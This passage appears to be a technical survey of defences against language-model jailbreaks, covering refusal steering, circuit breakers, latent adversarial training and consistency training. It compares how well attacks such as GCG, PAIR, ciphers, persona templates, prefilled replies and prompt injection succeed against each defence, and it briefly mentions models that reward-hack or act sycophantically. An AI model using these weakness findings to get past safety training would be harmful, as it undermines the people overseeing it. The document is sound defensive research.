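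The average attack success rate fell from 79% to 3% on Qwen and from 75% to 2% on Gemma. The largest failure was on Llama-3.1-8B, where 37% of requests written in a cipher still succeeded. The same refusal vector had stopped all of these requests when applied at a fixed strength, so the matrix probably applied it too weakly to them.

Further tests varied the steering strength, λ, against FlipAttack, which rearranges characters or words. At a strength of 0.4, three variants of the attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time. At 0.5, the default for Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded 0% to 16% of the time. A strength of only 0.1 stopped 99% of prompts from AdvPrompter, which uses another language model to write suffixes. A defender who tuned the strength on AdvPrompter alone would have had almost no protection against those FlipAttack variants.

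### FGAS: similarity to prototypes as a switch

Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, keep the fixed vector and concentrate on when to add it. Their method, FGAS, takes its signal from the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has gathered information from earlier tokens. The residual stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so the researchers expected a single feed-forward output to carry a cleaner trace of what the user wants. FGAS makes its decision as follows:

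1. It averages the feed-forward outputs at one middle layer over all the tokens of the prompt.
2. It reduces the average to 96 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the example prompts vary most. Call the result f.
3. It compares f with two prototypes, μ_h and μ_b, which are the averages for 505 harmful and 505 harmless examples.
4. It adds the refusal vector if

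cos(f, μ_h) − cos(f, μ_b) ≥ θ

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a prompt has a cosine of 0.6 with the harmful prototype and 0.1 with the harmless one, the difference is 0.5 and the switch turns on. The thresholds the team chose for its three models all lie within 0.04 of zero, so the switch in effect turns on when the prompt is more similar to the harmful prototype than to the harmless one.

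The tests applied five attacks to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and used HarmBench's classifier to score the responses. The attacks rewrite or disguise a request, for example as persuasion, code or formal logic. Average attack success fell from 34% to 2% on Phi4-mini, from 56% to 3% on Gemma3-4B and from 56% to 2% on Qwen3-8B. Full refusals on XSTest rose by 4 percentage points on Phi4-mini and by about 1 point on the other two models. Because the switch rarely turned on for harmless prompts, raising the strength from 0 to 3 on Qwen3-8B had little effect on ordinary tasks. Some attacks required more strength than others, with the formal-logic attack needing at least twice as much as one based on code. A fixed vector can't be strengthened in the same way without affecting ordinary tasks.

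CAST let slightly fewer attacks succeed than FGAS on Gemma3-4B (1.4% against 2.6%), but it cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 85% to 25%, apparently because its switch misclassified word problems as harmful requests. SCANS, another conditional method, barely responded to the attacks on Phi4-mini, yet on Qwen3-8B it lowered the share of XSTest prompts that the model didn't fully refuse from 95% to 42%. A faulty switch can therefore leave a steered model open to attacks or make it much less useful, even when the steering vector works.

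Luo and colleagues also argue that AlphaSteer depends on knowing attack patterns in advance and often does much worse on new ones. They didn't include AlphaSteer in their comparison, so they offer no direct evidence for this. AlphaSteer uses harmful prompts to compute the refusal vector and in the regression, but it computes its null space from harmless prompts alone.

### Gated steering in models without attention

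The models discussed so far all use attention, whereas state-space models such as Falcon-Mamba-7B carry information forward in a memory that they update at each token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether refusal steering also works in state-space models. In their method, a linear classifier reads the model's activations once per prompt. If it detects harm, a gate adds the refusal direction throughout the reply. Otherwise, the model runs as normal.

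The researchers tested 200 harmful requests under each of three jailbreaks. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model how to begin its answer.

| Jailbreak | No defence | Gated steering | Same vector on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 12.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% |

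Attack success under prefix injection averaged 3.3% over three runs with different random seeds. On HarmBench requests, it fell from 93.5% to 5.5%, so the protection doesn't seem specific to one list of requests.

The last two columns compare steering with and without the gate. Both versions stop the same share of attacks, so the gate helps by sparing harmless prompts. Because 30% of persona prompts succeeded in both versions, those failures probably came from the vector rather than the classifier.

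Suffixes found by search were less successful than personas. With the gate, the success rate of a suffix found without gradients fell from 97.5% to 6.5% on Falcon-Mamba, and that of GCG fell from 22% to 6%. Mistral-7B, an ordinary attention model, also improved against GCG, but the attack still succeeded on 18% of requests, down from 41%.

The study's most important comparison is with a much simpler program that uses the same classifier and returns a stock refusal whenever it detects harm. Gated steering only matched it. On OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless prompts, gated steering refused 46.3% and the simple program 47.5%. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore present the gate as evidence about where refusal is represented and don't claim that it is a better defence. For any method that switches steering on when it detects harm, it isn't clear what steering adds over a stock refusal, and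 the main comparisons for AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and FGAS don't include that baseline. One possible advantage is that a steered model can respond in degrees when the detector is unsure, but someone would need to show this.

The study also ran CAST on Falcon-Mamba. Attack success under prefix injection was 100%, but only about a tenth of the replies were coherent. Steering had made the rest incoherent, and the judge scored the incoherent text as compliance. Bosco and Srinivasan traced the failure to CAST's use of the residual stream to estimate the refusal direction. When they took the direction from a single layer's own output, it worked about equally well wherever they added it. Directions from the residual stream can't cause this failure in every model at every strength, since AdaSteer and AlphaSteer both use them and leave their models coherent.

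### Results by type of attack

The table shows one model from each study. The over-refusal column gives the rate without steering, then with it. For the first study, this rate covers harmless requests that the model didn't answer fully, averaged over XSTest and a similar set. For FGAS, it covers only full refusals on XSTest.

| Attack | Study | Model | Undefended | Steered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
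| **Suffix:** GCG | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 8% | 5% → 9% |
| GCG | Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 0% | 3% → 4% |
| Search without gradients | Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon-Mamba-7B | 97.5% | 6.5% | 12% → 12% |
| **Role-play template:** AIM | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 0% | 5% → 9% |
| AIM | Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 0% | 3% → 4% |
| Persona | Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon-Mamba-7B | 81.5% | 30% | 12% → 12% |
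| **Rewritten prompt:** ReNeLLM | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 4% | 5% → 9% |
| ReNeLLM | Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 2% | 3% → 4% |
| PAIR | Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 12% | 3% → 4% |
| ReNeLLM | Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 61% | 0% | 5% → 6% |
| **Prefilled reply** | No results | – | – | – | – |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. The first two studies ran attacks of the same name on the same model, with requests from the same source and GPT-4o as judge, yet GCG succeeded on 12% of requests to the undefended model in one and 78% in the other. Their results for other people's defences also disagree. With Surgical on Gemma-2-9B, the AIM template succeeded on 1% of requests in the first study and 98% in the second, although the two teams share several members. Differences in the exact prompts, the settings or the judge's instructions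 could each explain this. Only comparisons within a study mean much, and even those depend on how each team set up its competitors' methods.

Role-play gives the least consistent results, although measurements on unsteered models suggested that persona templates would be easy for a refusal vector to stop. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer both stopped AIM completely on Qwen. But persona prompts were the hardest of the three jailbreaks on Falcon-Mamba, and on Mistral-7B the gate gave no improvement over the undefended rate. Resistance to one template is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. These tests also use single prompts, so they don't cover personas that build up over a long conversation.

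Conditional steering seems to work well against rewritten prompts. This is slightly surprising, given how close CodeAttack's prompts came to harmless ones in the earlier measurements. Evidently the activations still reflect enough of the harmful content for the attacks in these sets. The Cipher result on Llama is the main sign of a limit. The undefended rates for ciphers and rare languages may overstate how often those attacks succeed, because the judge in the AdaSteer study checked only whether the model had explicitly refused. A model that failed to decode the request and replied with nonsense would count as jailbroken.

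No study in the table lists a prefilled reply among its attacks. The closest is prefix injection, which instructs the model to begin its reply in a certain way, but the model can fail to follow that instruction.

### Overlap between tuning and testing

A low attack success rate is weaker evidence that a defence works if its designers tuned it on similar attacks or on the same harmful requests. The four studies differ in how well they avoid this overlap.

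AdaSteer's validation set contained four popular role-play templates, and AIM, the role-play attack in the main test, came from the same ranked list of five. Success against AIM shows transfer to a new template but not to a new kind of attack. The ciphers, translated requests and code-based rewrites are better evidence because they don't resemble anything in the validation set. AdvBench supplied requests both for computing the directions and for the tests. Zhao and colleagues state that the jailbreaks used for tuning didn't overlap with the test data, but they don't describe removing similar requests from the data used to compute the directions. The risk of memorisation is probably small, as they needed only 5 to 15 answered harmful requests per model.

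Sheng and colleagues took the most care to keep the training and test data separate. They removed training requests that were identical or similar in meaning to the test requests, and report that none of the seven attack families appears in the training data. A measure of shared wording between training and test prompts averaged 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, their harmful training set included 1,000 prompts from a jailbreak collection, so AlphaSteer was trained on other kinds of jailbreaks.

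FGAS's harmful prototype came from AdvBench, and its test requests came from JailbreakBench, which partly draws on AdvBench. The team deleted exact matches, which removed only 15 of the 520 AdvBench requests. Reworded versions of test requests could have remained in the prototype data, though the attacks then heavily disguised the test requests.

Bosco and Srinivasan trained their classifier on both harmful and harmless prompts inside jailbreak templates, so that it would not react to the template alone. Before this step, it flagged 78% of harmless requests in jailbreak templates, and afterwards it flagged none. But its harmless training prompts came from the same source as the XSTest prompts used to test over-refusal, so the unchanged rate of 12% on that test is weak evidence. The refusal rate of almost half on OR-Bench-hard is probably a better guide to how the classifier would treat unfamiliar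 requests that only sound dangerous.

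## Defences trained into the weights and their test results

A steering vector protects a model only while software adds it to the activations at inference. The main alternative is to fine-tune the model to resist jailbreaks without intervention at inference. Ordinary refusal training uses examples of harmful requests and refusals. The methods in this section also measure or perturb the model's activations during training, so they are the trained defences most similar to steering.

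### Representation rerouting

The best-known method is representation rerouting, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced as a type of "circuit breaker". They argue that refusal training teaches a model to turn requests down but leaves intact the internal processes that produce harmful text. Those processes still work once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Representation rerouting tries to disrupt them directly, using two sets of text:

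- The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful replies, which a language model without safety training wrote.
- The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before. It includes ordinary conversations, the harmless requests in XSTest and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.

Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its activations on a request may reflect refusal more than the production of harmful text. For this model, the researchers added harmful replies without the corresponding requests. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

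During training, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let h be the frozen model's activation on some piece of text and h′ the activation of the model in training. On the circuit-breaker set, the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 0 when the two activations are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss reaches its minimum there and stays at zero for wider angles. If h is (3, 4), for example, then h′ = (8, −6) has a loss of zero, because 3 × 8 + 4 × (−6) = 0. The new activation is also twice as long, but length doesn't affect the loss. Zou and colleagues often saw the activations grow much larger on harmful text.

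On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r. The weights change with the training step t, out of a total of T steps:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

With α = 10, the value the researchers used for Llama-3, the weight on the loss for disrupting harmful text falls from about 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end. The weight on the loss for preserving everything else rises from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

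Under attack, a model trained this way often starts to write harmful content instead of refusing, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

### How rerouting differs from steering

| | Steering towards refusal | Representation rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Activations, while the model runs | Weights, before anyone uses the model |
| When it acts | On every prompt, or on prompts that a conditional method selects | When the activations resemble those of harmful text, including partway through a reply |
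| What it targets | Usually the prompt, so that the model declines it | The harmful output, so that the model can't continue it |
| Who can switch it off | Anyone who runs the model, by setting the strength to zero | Only someone who can change the weights, intervene on the activations or obtain the original model |

The difference in target matters most for disguised requests. A prompt that looks harmless can get past a check that runs before the reply, but the attack succeeds only if the reply contains harmful text. *HARC*'s measurements during the reply give some support for relying on this.

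Steering is easy to switch off, which is partly an advantage. If a steered model refuses too much, its operator can lower the steering strength at once, whereas a rerouted model would need to be retrained. The trained defence is more useful for models with public weights, because it comes with the weights and users have to do some work to remove it.

Fine-tuning and activation steering can each compute some functions that the other can't. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers part of a layer that receives an activation x and returns x + W₂F(x). Fine-tuning the matrix W₂ changes only the second term, whereas steering after this step acts on the sum and can't treat the two terms separately.

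### The 2024 results for rerouting

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as judge and manual checks of its decisions. These are attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Original model | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human-written templates | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG suffixes | 44.5% | 2.5% |
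| Translated requests | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering against refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The average also covers AutoDAN and TAP. On Mistral-7B, which had weaker safety training, average attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10, fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral.

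Two of the tests used attacks that can't be carried out through a prompt alone. In one, the attacker optimised the vectors that represent the input, which didn't have to match real words. In the other, the attacker steered the model away from refusal. The low success rates in these tests show that a defence in the weights can withstand some hostile steering. The test with prefilled replies covers an attack that the steering studies left out.

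The researchers also compared rerouting with a version of Mistral adversarially trained on GCG suffixes. That model did slightly better than rerouting against GCG (7.8% vs. 11.2%) but much worse against PAIR (59.9% vs. 23.3%). This suggests that training on one type of attack may not protect a model from others.

Gated steering had only matched a detector that returns a stock refusal, and Zou and colleagues tested rerouting against a similar defence. They trained classifiers to monitor the activations at every token of the reply and return a refusal if they detected harm, with the false-alarm rate set to match the rerouted model's. Averaged over five tests on Llama-3, attack success was 6.8% with the better classifier and 3.1% with rerouting. The gap may be larger against a determined attacker, because none of the attacks had been optimised to fool the classifier.

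Over-refusal rose from 2.2% in the original Llama-3 to 6.2% in the rerouted model, measured on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. XSTest can't fairly measure over-refusal for this method because its prompts were in the retain set.

The tests left out many-shot prompts, ciphers and attacks spread over several turns. Zou and colleagues had also chosen their training settings using static attacks from HarmBench's validation set, so not all the test attacks were completely new. The defence did worse in later tests, where attackers adapted to it.

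### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for jailbreaks by disturbing its activations during training. This avoids having to generate large numbers of real jailbreaks, which is slow. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ. Training alternates between two steps:

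1. With the weights fixed, an optimiser searches for a perturbation δ that makes ỹ as likely as possible when added to the activations on x. A limit on the length of δ keeps the disturbance moderate.
2. With δ still in place, the training adjusts the weights to make y more likely and ỹ less likely.

The perturbation works like a steering vector that suppresses refusal, except that the optimiser computes a new one for every request. The model learns to refuse despite the perturbation.

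On Llama-3-8B, the full procedure cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, that of prefilled replies from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of many-shot prompts combined with GCG from 16.5% to zero. These are averages over three training runs. Latent adversarial training accounts for only part of the improvement, because refusal training alone cut the three rates to 3.9%, 13.5% and 3.3%, and the full procedure also included adversarial training on the input embeddings. With the full procedure, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

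*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the simulated attacks in this kind of training cover too narrow a range of behaviour. Another concern is that the training can concentrate refusal in fewer directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found this in Llama-2-7B after an earlier form of the training, in which the perturbation doesn't target a specific harmful reply. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the original model. The researchers had expected the training to spread refusal over more directions.

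They then projected out each model's own refusal direction. The trained model still refused 17% of 520 harmful requests and the original model refused 20%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The training apparently gave no extra protection against someone who can edit activations. A defence trained into the weights can still depend on a few directions that a steering vector can target.

### Activation consistency training

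A model may refuse a plain request and then answer the same request inside a jailbreak. Consistency training uses the model's own response to the plain request as the target for the disguised one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this idea:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. It trains the model to answer the disguised prompt with the text that it wrote in response to the plain one.
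- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations. It trains the model to process the end of the disguised prompt as it would the end of the plain one.

ACT grew out of an experiment that changed no weights. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the user's answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting a single layer achieved only 65%. This method can't be used against a real jailbreak, because the defender doesn't have the plain version of the prompt. ACT instead trains the model to produce the plain version's activations when it is given the altered prompt.

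In the 2025 tests, BCT blocked more attacks than ACT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the ACT model answered 88.3%.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, repeated the comparison on five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model received about 100 training pairs, made up of a harmful request from HarmBench and a jailbreak that rewrote it, mostly with PAIR. The two prompts may have no wording in common, but both end with the same fixed tokens from the chat format, typically about six. ACT minimises

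L = Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_old(plain)‖²

where the sum runs over every layer and all of the shared tokens. The frozen original model supplies h_old. A second term applies the same loss to 100 harmless prompts, with the plain prompt on both sides, to keep their activations from drifting. BCT used the same pairs, but had to learn whole chains of thought and replies.

In the worked example of fixed steering, two jailbreaks lowered a refusal component of 10 to 3 and −1, and the vector added 5 to every prompt. ACT's training target is 10 in both cases, which requires corrections of 7 and 11, and no change on harmless prompts. Its loss also penalises shifts in every other direction, which a refusal vector can't undo.

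### Results against fixed and learned attacks

The fixed test used one ready-made jailbreak for each of 98 HarmBench requests that were not in the training data. A version of StrongREJECT's judge scored the replies. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% [52.8, 71.5] | 18.4% [12.0, 27.2] | 0.0% [0.0, 3.8] |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% [53.3, 72.1] | 51.0% [41.3, 60.7] | 2.4% [0.7, 7.7] |
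| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% [64.0, 81.2] | 14.3% [8.7, 22.6] | 11.2% [6.4, 19.0] |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% [21.9, 39.6] | 0.0% [0.0, 3.8] | 1.0% [0.2, 5.5] |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% [7.1, 20.1] | 0.0% [0.0, 3.8] | 4.5% [1.8, 10.8] |

Shah and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each model, defended or undefended. Each attacker was a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on 15 requests, with the judge's score as its reward. They then tested it on those 15 requests and 85 new ones. It had 40 attempts at each request, in eight sessions of five, and could use the target's reply to revise its prompt. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

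| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% [96, 100] | 30% [22, 40] | 0% [0, 4] |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% [96, 100] | 36% [27, 46] | 14% [8, 22] |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% [84, 92] | 57% [53, 61] | 33% [29, 37] |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% [91, 99] | 15% [9, 24] | 0% [0, 4] |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% [87, 97] | 1% [0, 6] | 1% [0, 6] |

The intervals for Gemma-4 look too narrow for 100 requests, since the usual formula gives about 25% to 43% for a rate of 33%. Even so, ACT did much better than BCT on four of the five models, and the two tied on GPT-OSS-20B. BCT had been slightly ahead on two models against the fixed attacks, so testing with those attacks alone would have been misleading about which method was stronger.

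The learned attacker never saw the target's gradients, and Shah and colleagues say that white-box attacks might get past both defences. An attacker that almost never succeeds also gets little reward to learn from, so a success rate near zero might partly reflect a poorly trained attacker.

Results were worse for prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a web page, contains instructions for the model to follow. Shah and colleagues trained separate versions of the models against it and gave a learned attacker eight attempts per example. With ACT, the attacker succeeded on 37% of test examples with GPT-OSS-20B, 59% with Qwen3-8B and nearly all with Gemma-4.

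ACT's advantage may come from its loss covering the last tokens before the chain of thought begins, so that refusal may already be determined before the model reasons about the request. To test this, the researchers replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one from the original model that concluded in favour of answering. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models usually went on to answer. On Qwen3-8B, the ACT model refused all 82 prompts even when its reply already began with a compliant sentence.

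ACT reduced general ability more than BCT did. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, including drops from 83.1% to 75.2% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 80.3% to 75.0% on Qwen3-8B, while BCT lowered it by 0.4 to 2.4 points. The study doesn't report how often the jailbreak-trained models refused harmless requests that sound harmful, so it's hard to compare them with AdaSteer or AlphaSteer on over-refusal.

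Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well on the plain prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied ACT to models with known flaws. ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, in all 20 comparisons, but increased sycophancy in 18 of 20.

### How far a trained defence reduces to a steering vector

Shah and colleagues then tried to extract ACT's defence as a steering vector. For each layer, they took the average difference between the activations of the ACT model and the original on the training jailbreaks, at the shared tokens:

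d = average of (h_ACT − h_original), scaled to length one

They added d to the original model at its later layers to see if it would start refusing jailbreaks, and subtracted it from the ACT model to see if it would stop. They also added d to the original model on harmless prompts. These are the refusal rates for Qwen3-8B:

| Strength | Original + d, jailbreaks | ACT − d, jailbreaks | Original + d, harmless prompts |
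|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% [51.3, 70.3] | 58.2% [48.3, 67.4] | 0.0% [0.0, 3.8] |
| 10 | 100.0% [95.5, 100.0] | 1.2% [0.2, 6.6] | 20.7% [13.4, 30.7] |

Without steering, the original model refused about 1% of the jailbreaks and the ACT model refused 96%. Steering at a strength of 10 almost swapped these rates. A single direction could therefore both produce the refusals that ACT had added and remove them. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal, and they read a sample of the other replies to check what they contained.

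The direction's origin helps to explain why this works. If training had succeeded perfectly, the ACT model's activations on each jailbreak would equal the original model's activations on the plain request. The vector before scaling would then be

average of (h_original(plain) − h_original(disguised))

which is the average shift that the jailbreaks cause, with its sign reversed. In that ideal case, a defender could compute the vector from the original model without any training. A constant vector would work well if most jailbreaks shifted the activations in roughly the same way, as Ball and colleagues' results for suffixes suggest some do.

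But the average leaves out the variation between prompts. ACT learns to correct each jailbreak by a different amount and to leave harmless prompts alone, much as AlphaSteer's matrix does, while the constant vector makes the same change to every prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the constant vector at a strength of 5 caused no refusals of harmless prompts but missed nearly 40% of the jailbreaks. At a strength of 10, it stopped every jailbreak but made the model refuse a fifth of harmless prompts. A strength in between might have done better, but the table has no result for one.

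The other four models gave weaker results:

- On Qwen3-1.7B, a strength of 20 produced the same exchange, with 99% refusal in the steered original and none in the steered ACT model. Refusals of harmless prompts rose to 56%.
- On Phi-4-reasoning, the original model refused 72% of jailbreaks with the vector added, and the ACT model only 5% with it subtracted. Many replies in the second of these tests were empty, as were many on harmless prompts, where 36% counted as refusals.
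- On Gemma-4-E4B, adding the vector raised refusal of jailbreaks from 7% to 34%. Subtracting it had no effect on the ACT model, which still refused 98%.
- On GPT-OSS-20B, adding the vector at a strength of 400 brought refusal of jailbreaks to 53%. The outputs in the other two tests were too degraded to interpret.

Shah and colleagues describe the last three as partial replications and suspect they hadn't found the right layers, tokens or strengths. That could be true, but the defence may also be less linear in those models. Gemma-4 is the clearest case, since its ACT model kept refusing after they subtracted the vector. As *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) points out, successful steering shows that a model's safety behaviour is sensitive to a direction at particular layers, but not that the model represents safety only in that direction.

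Representation rerouting seems less likely to reduce to a single vector. Its loss pushes each harmful activation away from its own original direction, and different activations can move in different ways to achieve this. When Zou and colleagues instead pushed all of them towards one fixed random direction, training failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral it converged, and average attack success was lower than with rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 to 7.1. No one in these studies subtracted a rerouted model's average shift, as Shah and colleagues did for ACT, so it is unknown how much of the defence a single vector could account for.

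The most useful missing test for steering is to train an attacker against a model steered with the vector taken from ACT. Shah and colleagues tried the vector only on the fixed jailbreaks, where the Qwen results were strong. It isn't clear whether the vector would keep ACT's resistance to attacks that adapt.

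## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

Ready-made jailbreaks usually predate the defences they are used to test. An attacker who knows about the defence can keep changing the prompt until it works, but few studies of steering include such an attacker.

In the worked example of fixed steering, the unsteered model withstands a push of up to 4 against refusal, and the steered model up to 9. A search run on the unsteered model can stop as soon as it finds a prompt with a push of 5. That prompt fails on the steered model, which makes the defence look sound. The same search run on the steered model would have continued and might have found a prompt with a push of 10, enough to overcome the steering.

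### The lesson from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, taught the field that an evaluation of a defence is convincing only if it includes strong attackers who adapt to that defence. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and for years teams published defences that other teams soon broke with variants of simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for the rule.

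The 2018 paper's title refers to the problem of "obfuscated gradients". Many attacks use gradients to decide how to change the input, and a defence can make the gradients useless without removing the inputs that fool the model. Failing to find such inputs is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the researcher has some reason to think the search could have succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues argue that language models are now tested worse than image classifiers were a decade ago. Teams reuse fixed lists of jailbreaks, or run a general search such as GCG on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. Gradient searches are also unreliable on text, so they recommend using human testers and attacks that work directly on the wording. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their contest collectively succeeded every time.

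### A steering field trained on simulated jailbreaks

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) has the most direct test of refusal steering against an adapting attacker. The paper starts from a weakness in AlphaSteer and proposes a method to prepare for unknown jailbreaks. The team trained AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B with some families of jailbreak and tested it on others. With GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz (which generates jailbreak templates) in the training data, those three attacks scored 8%, 2% and 4%, but PAIR scored 36% and TAP 37%. When the training data covered all six families in the test, every attack scored below 9%. These results support a criticism of AlphaSteer that Luo and colleagues had made but not tested.

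The percentages are average StrongREJECT scores, so 8% could mean that 8 replies in 100 were fully useful or that 16 were half useful.

The new method uses no jailbreaks in training. It simulates their effect on the activations instead:

1. The researchers record h_r, the activation on a plain harmful request that the model refuses.
2. They search for directions that, when added at an early layer, cause a large and consistent change at a later layer. A penalty keeps the directions different from one another. Nothing in the search mentions harm or refusal, but many of the directions turn out to stop the model from refusing.
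3. They add one of these directions, v, at a strength R, which gives a simulated jailbroken activation h_j = h_r + Rv.

For each request, an average of 148 out of 512 directions turned a refusal into a substantially harmful answer on Llama-3-8B, and an average of 267 did so on Mistral-7B.

The defence itself is a small neural network, f, that assigns a single number to each activation. One can think of the number as height on a map, with refused requests on high ground. Steering moves an activation uphill in small steps:

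h ← h + η∇f(h)

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the slope at h, and η is the step size. The software repeats the step 20 times. Because the slope differs from place to place, each prompt gets its own correction, and the team calls the whole pattern a steering field. Training minimises

−[average f(h_r) − average f(other activations)] + 100 · average ‖∇f(h_b)‖² − average ‖∇f(h_j)‖²

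where h_b is the activation on a harmless prompt. The first term puts refused requests higher than everything else. The second flattens the ground around harmless prompts, so that steering barely moves them, and its weight of 100 makes this a priority. The third makes the ground steep around simulated jailbreaks. A further penalty keeps the slope from rising much above 1.

With Mistral's step size of 0.2, a slope of 1 moves an activation 4 units over the 20 steps, while a slope of 0.05 moves it only 0.2 units. The limit on the slope also limits the field's correction to about 4 units, so a jailbreak that displaced an activation much further could still get through.

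Training alternates between attack and defence. The attack stage looks for directions that move the activation to places where the field's slope is too gentle to bring it back, and the defence stage makes the field steeper there. This resembles latent adversarial training, except that it uses the simulated attacks to train a separate network and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the team simulated only attacks that made the reply begin with a fixed, compliant opening, the simulated activations resembled fewer kinds of real jailbreak and the defence was weaker.

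### Direct comparison with the trained defences

The study also tested representation rerouting and latent adversarial training on the same models, with the same attacks and judge. This makes it the best available comparison between steering and defences that change the model's weights, though only for attacks that do not adapt to the defence. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Test | No defence | Steering field | Rerouting | Latent adversarial training |
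|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 63.3% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| PAIR, rewritten prompts | 62.9% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| TAP, rewritten prompts | 65.5% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| AutoDAN, long templates | 74.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| GPTFuzz, long templates | 51.3% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Few-shot examples | 40.6% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.7% | 20.7% | 83.3% | 32.3% |

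The steering field and rerouting scored almost the same in the first six rows, and also on the other two models. On Llama-3-8B, the average score over the six attacks was 4.0% with the steering field, 3.9% with rerouting and 5.1% with latent adversarial training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 4.5%, 5.7% and 5.8%. AlphaSteer's averages were close too, between 4.5% and 5.9%, but on Mistral at least, it was trained on all six kinds of attack, whereas the steering field was trained on none.

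The methods differ much more in over-refusal. Llama-3-8B refused 7% of harmless requests without a defence, 17% with the steering field, 38% with latent adversarial training and 49% with rerouting. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 5%, 23%, 28% and 36%. All these requests came from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that can seem harmful. This probably favours the steering field, whose training data included 500 OR-Bench prompts. Rerouted Llama-3 refused only 6.2% of the requests from real conversations that Zou and colleagues used, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompts.

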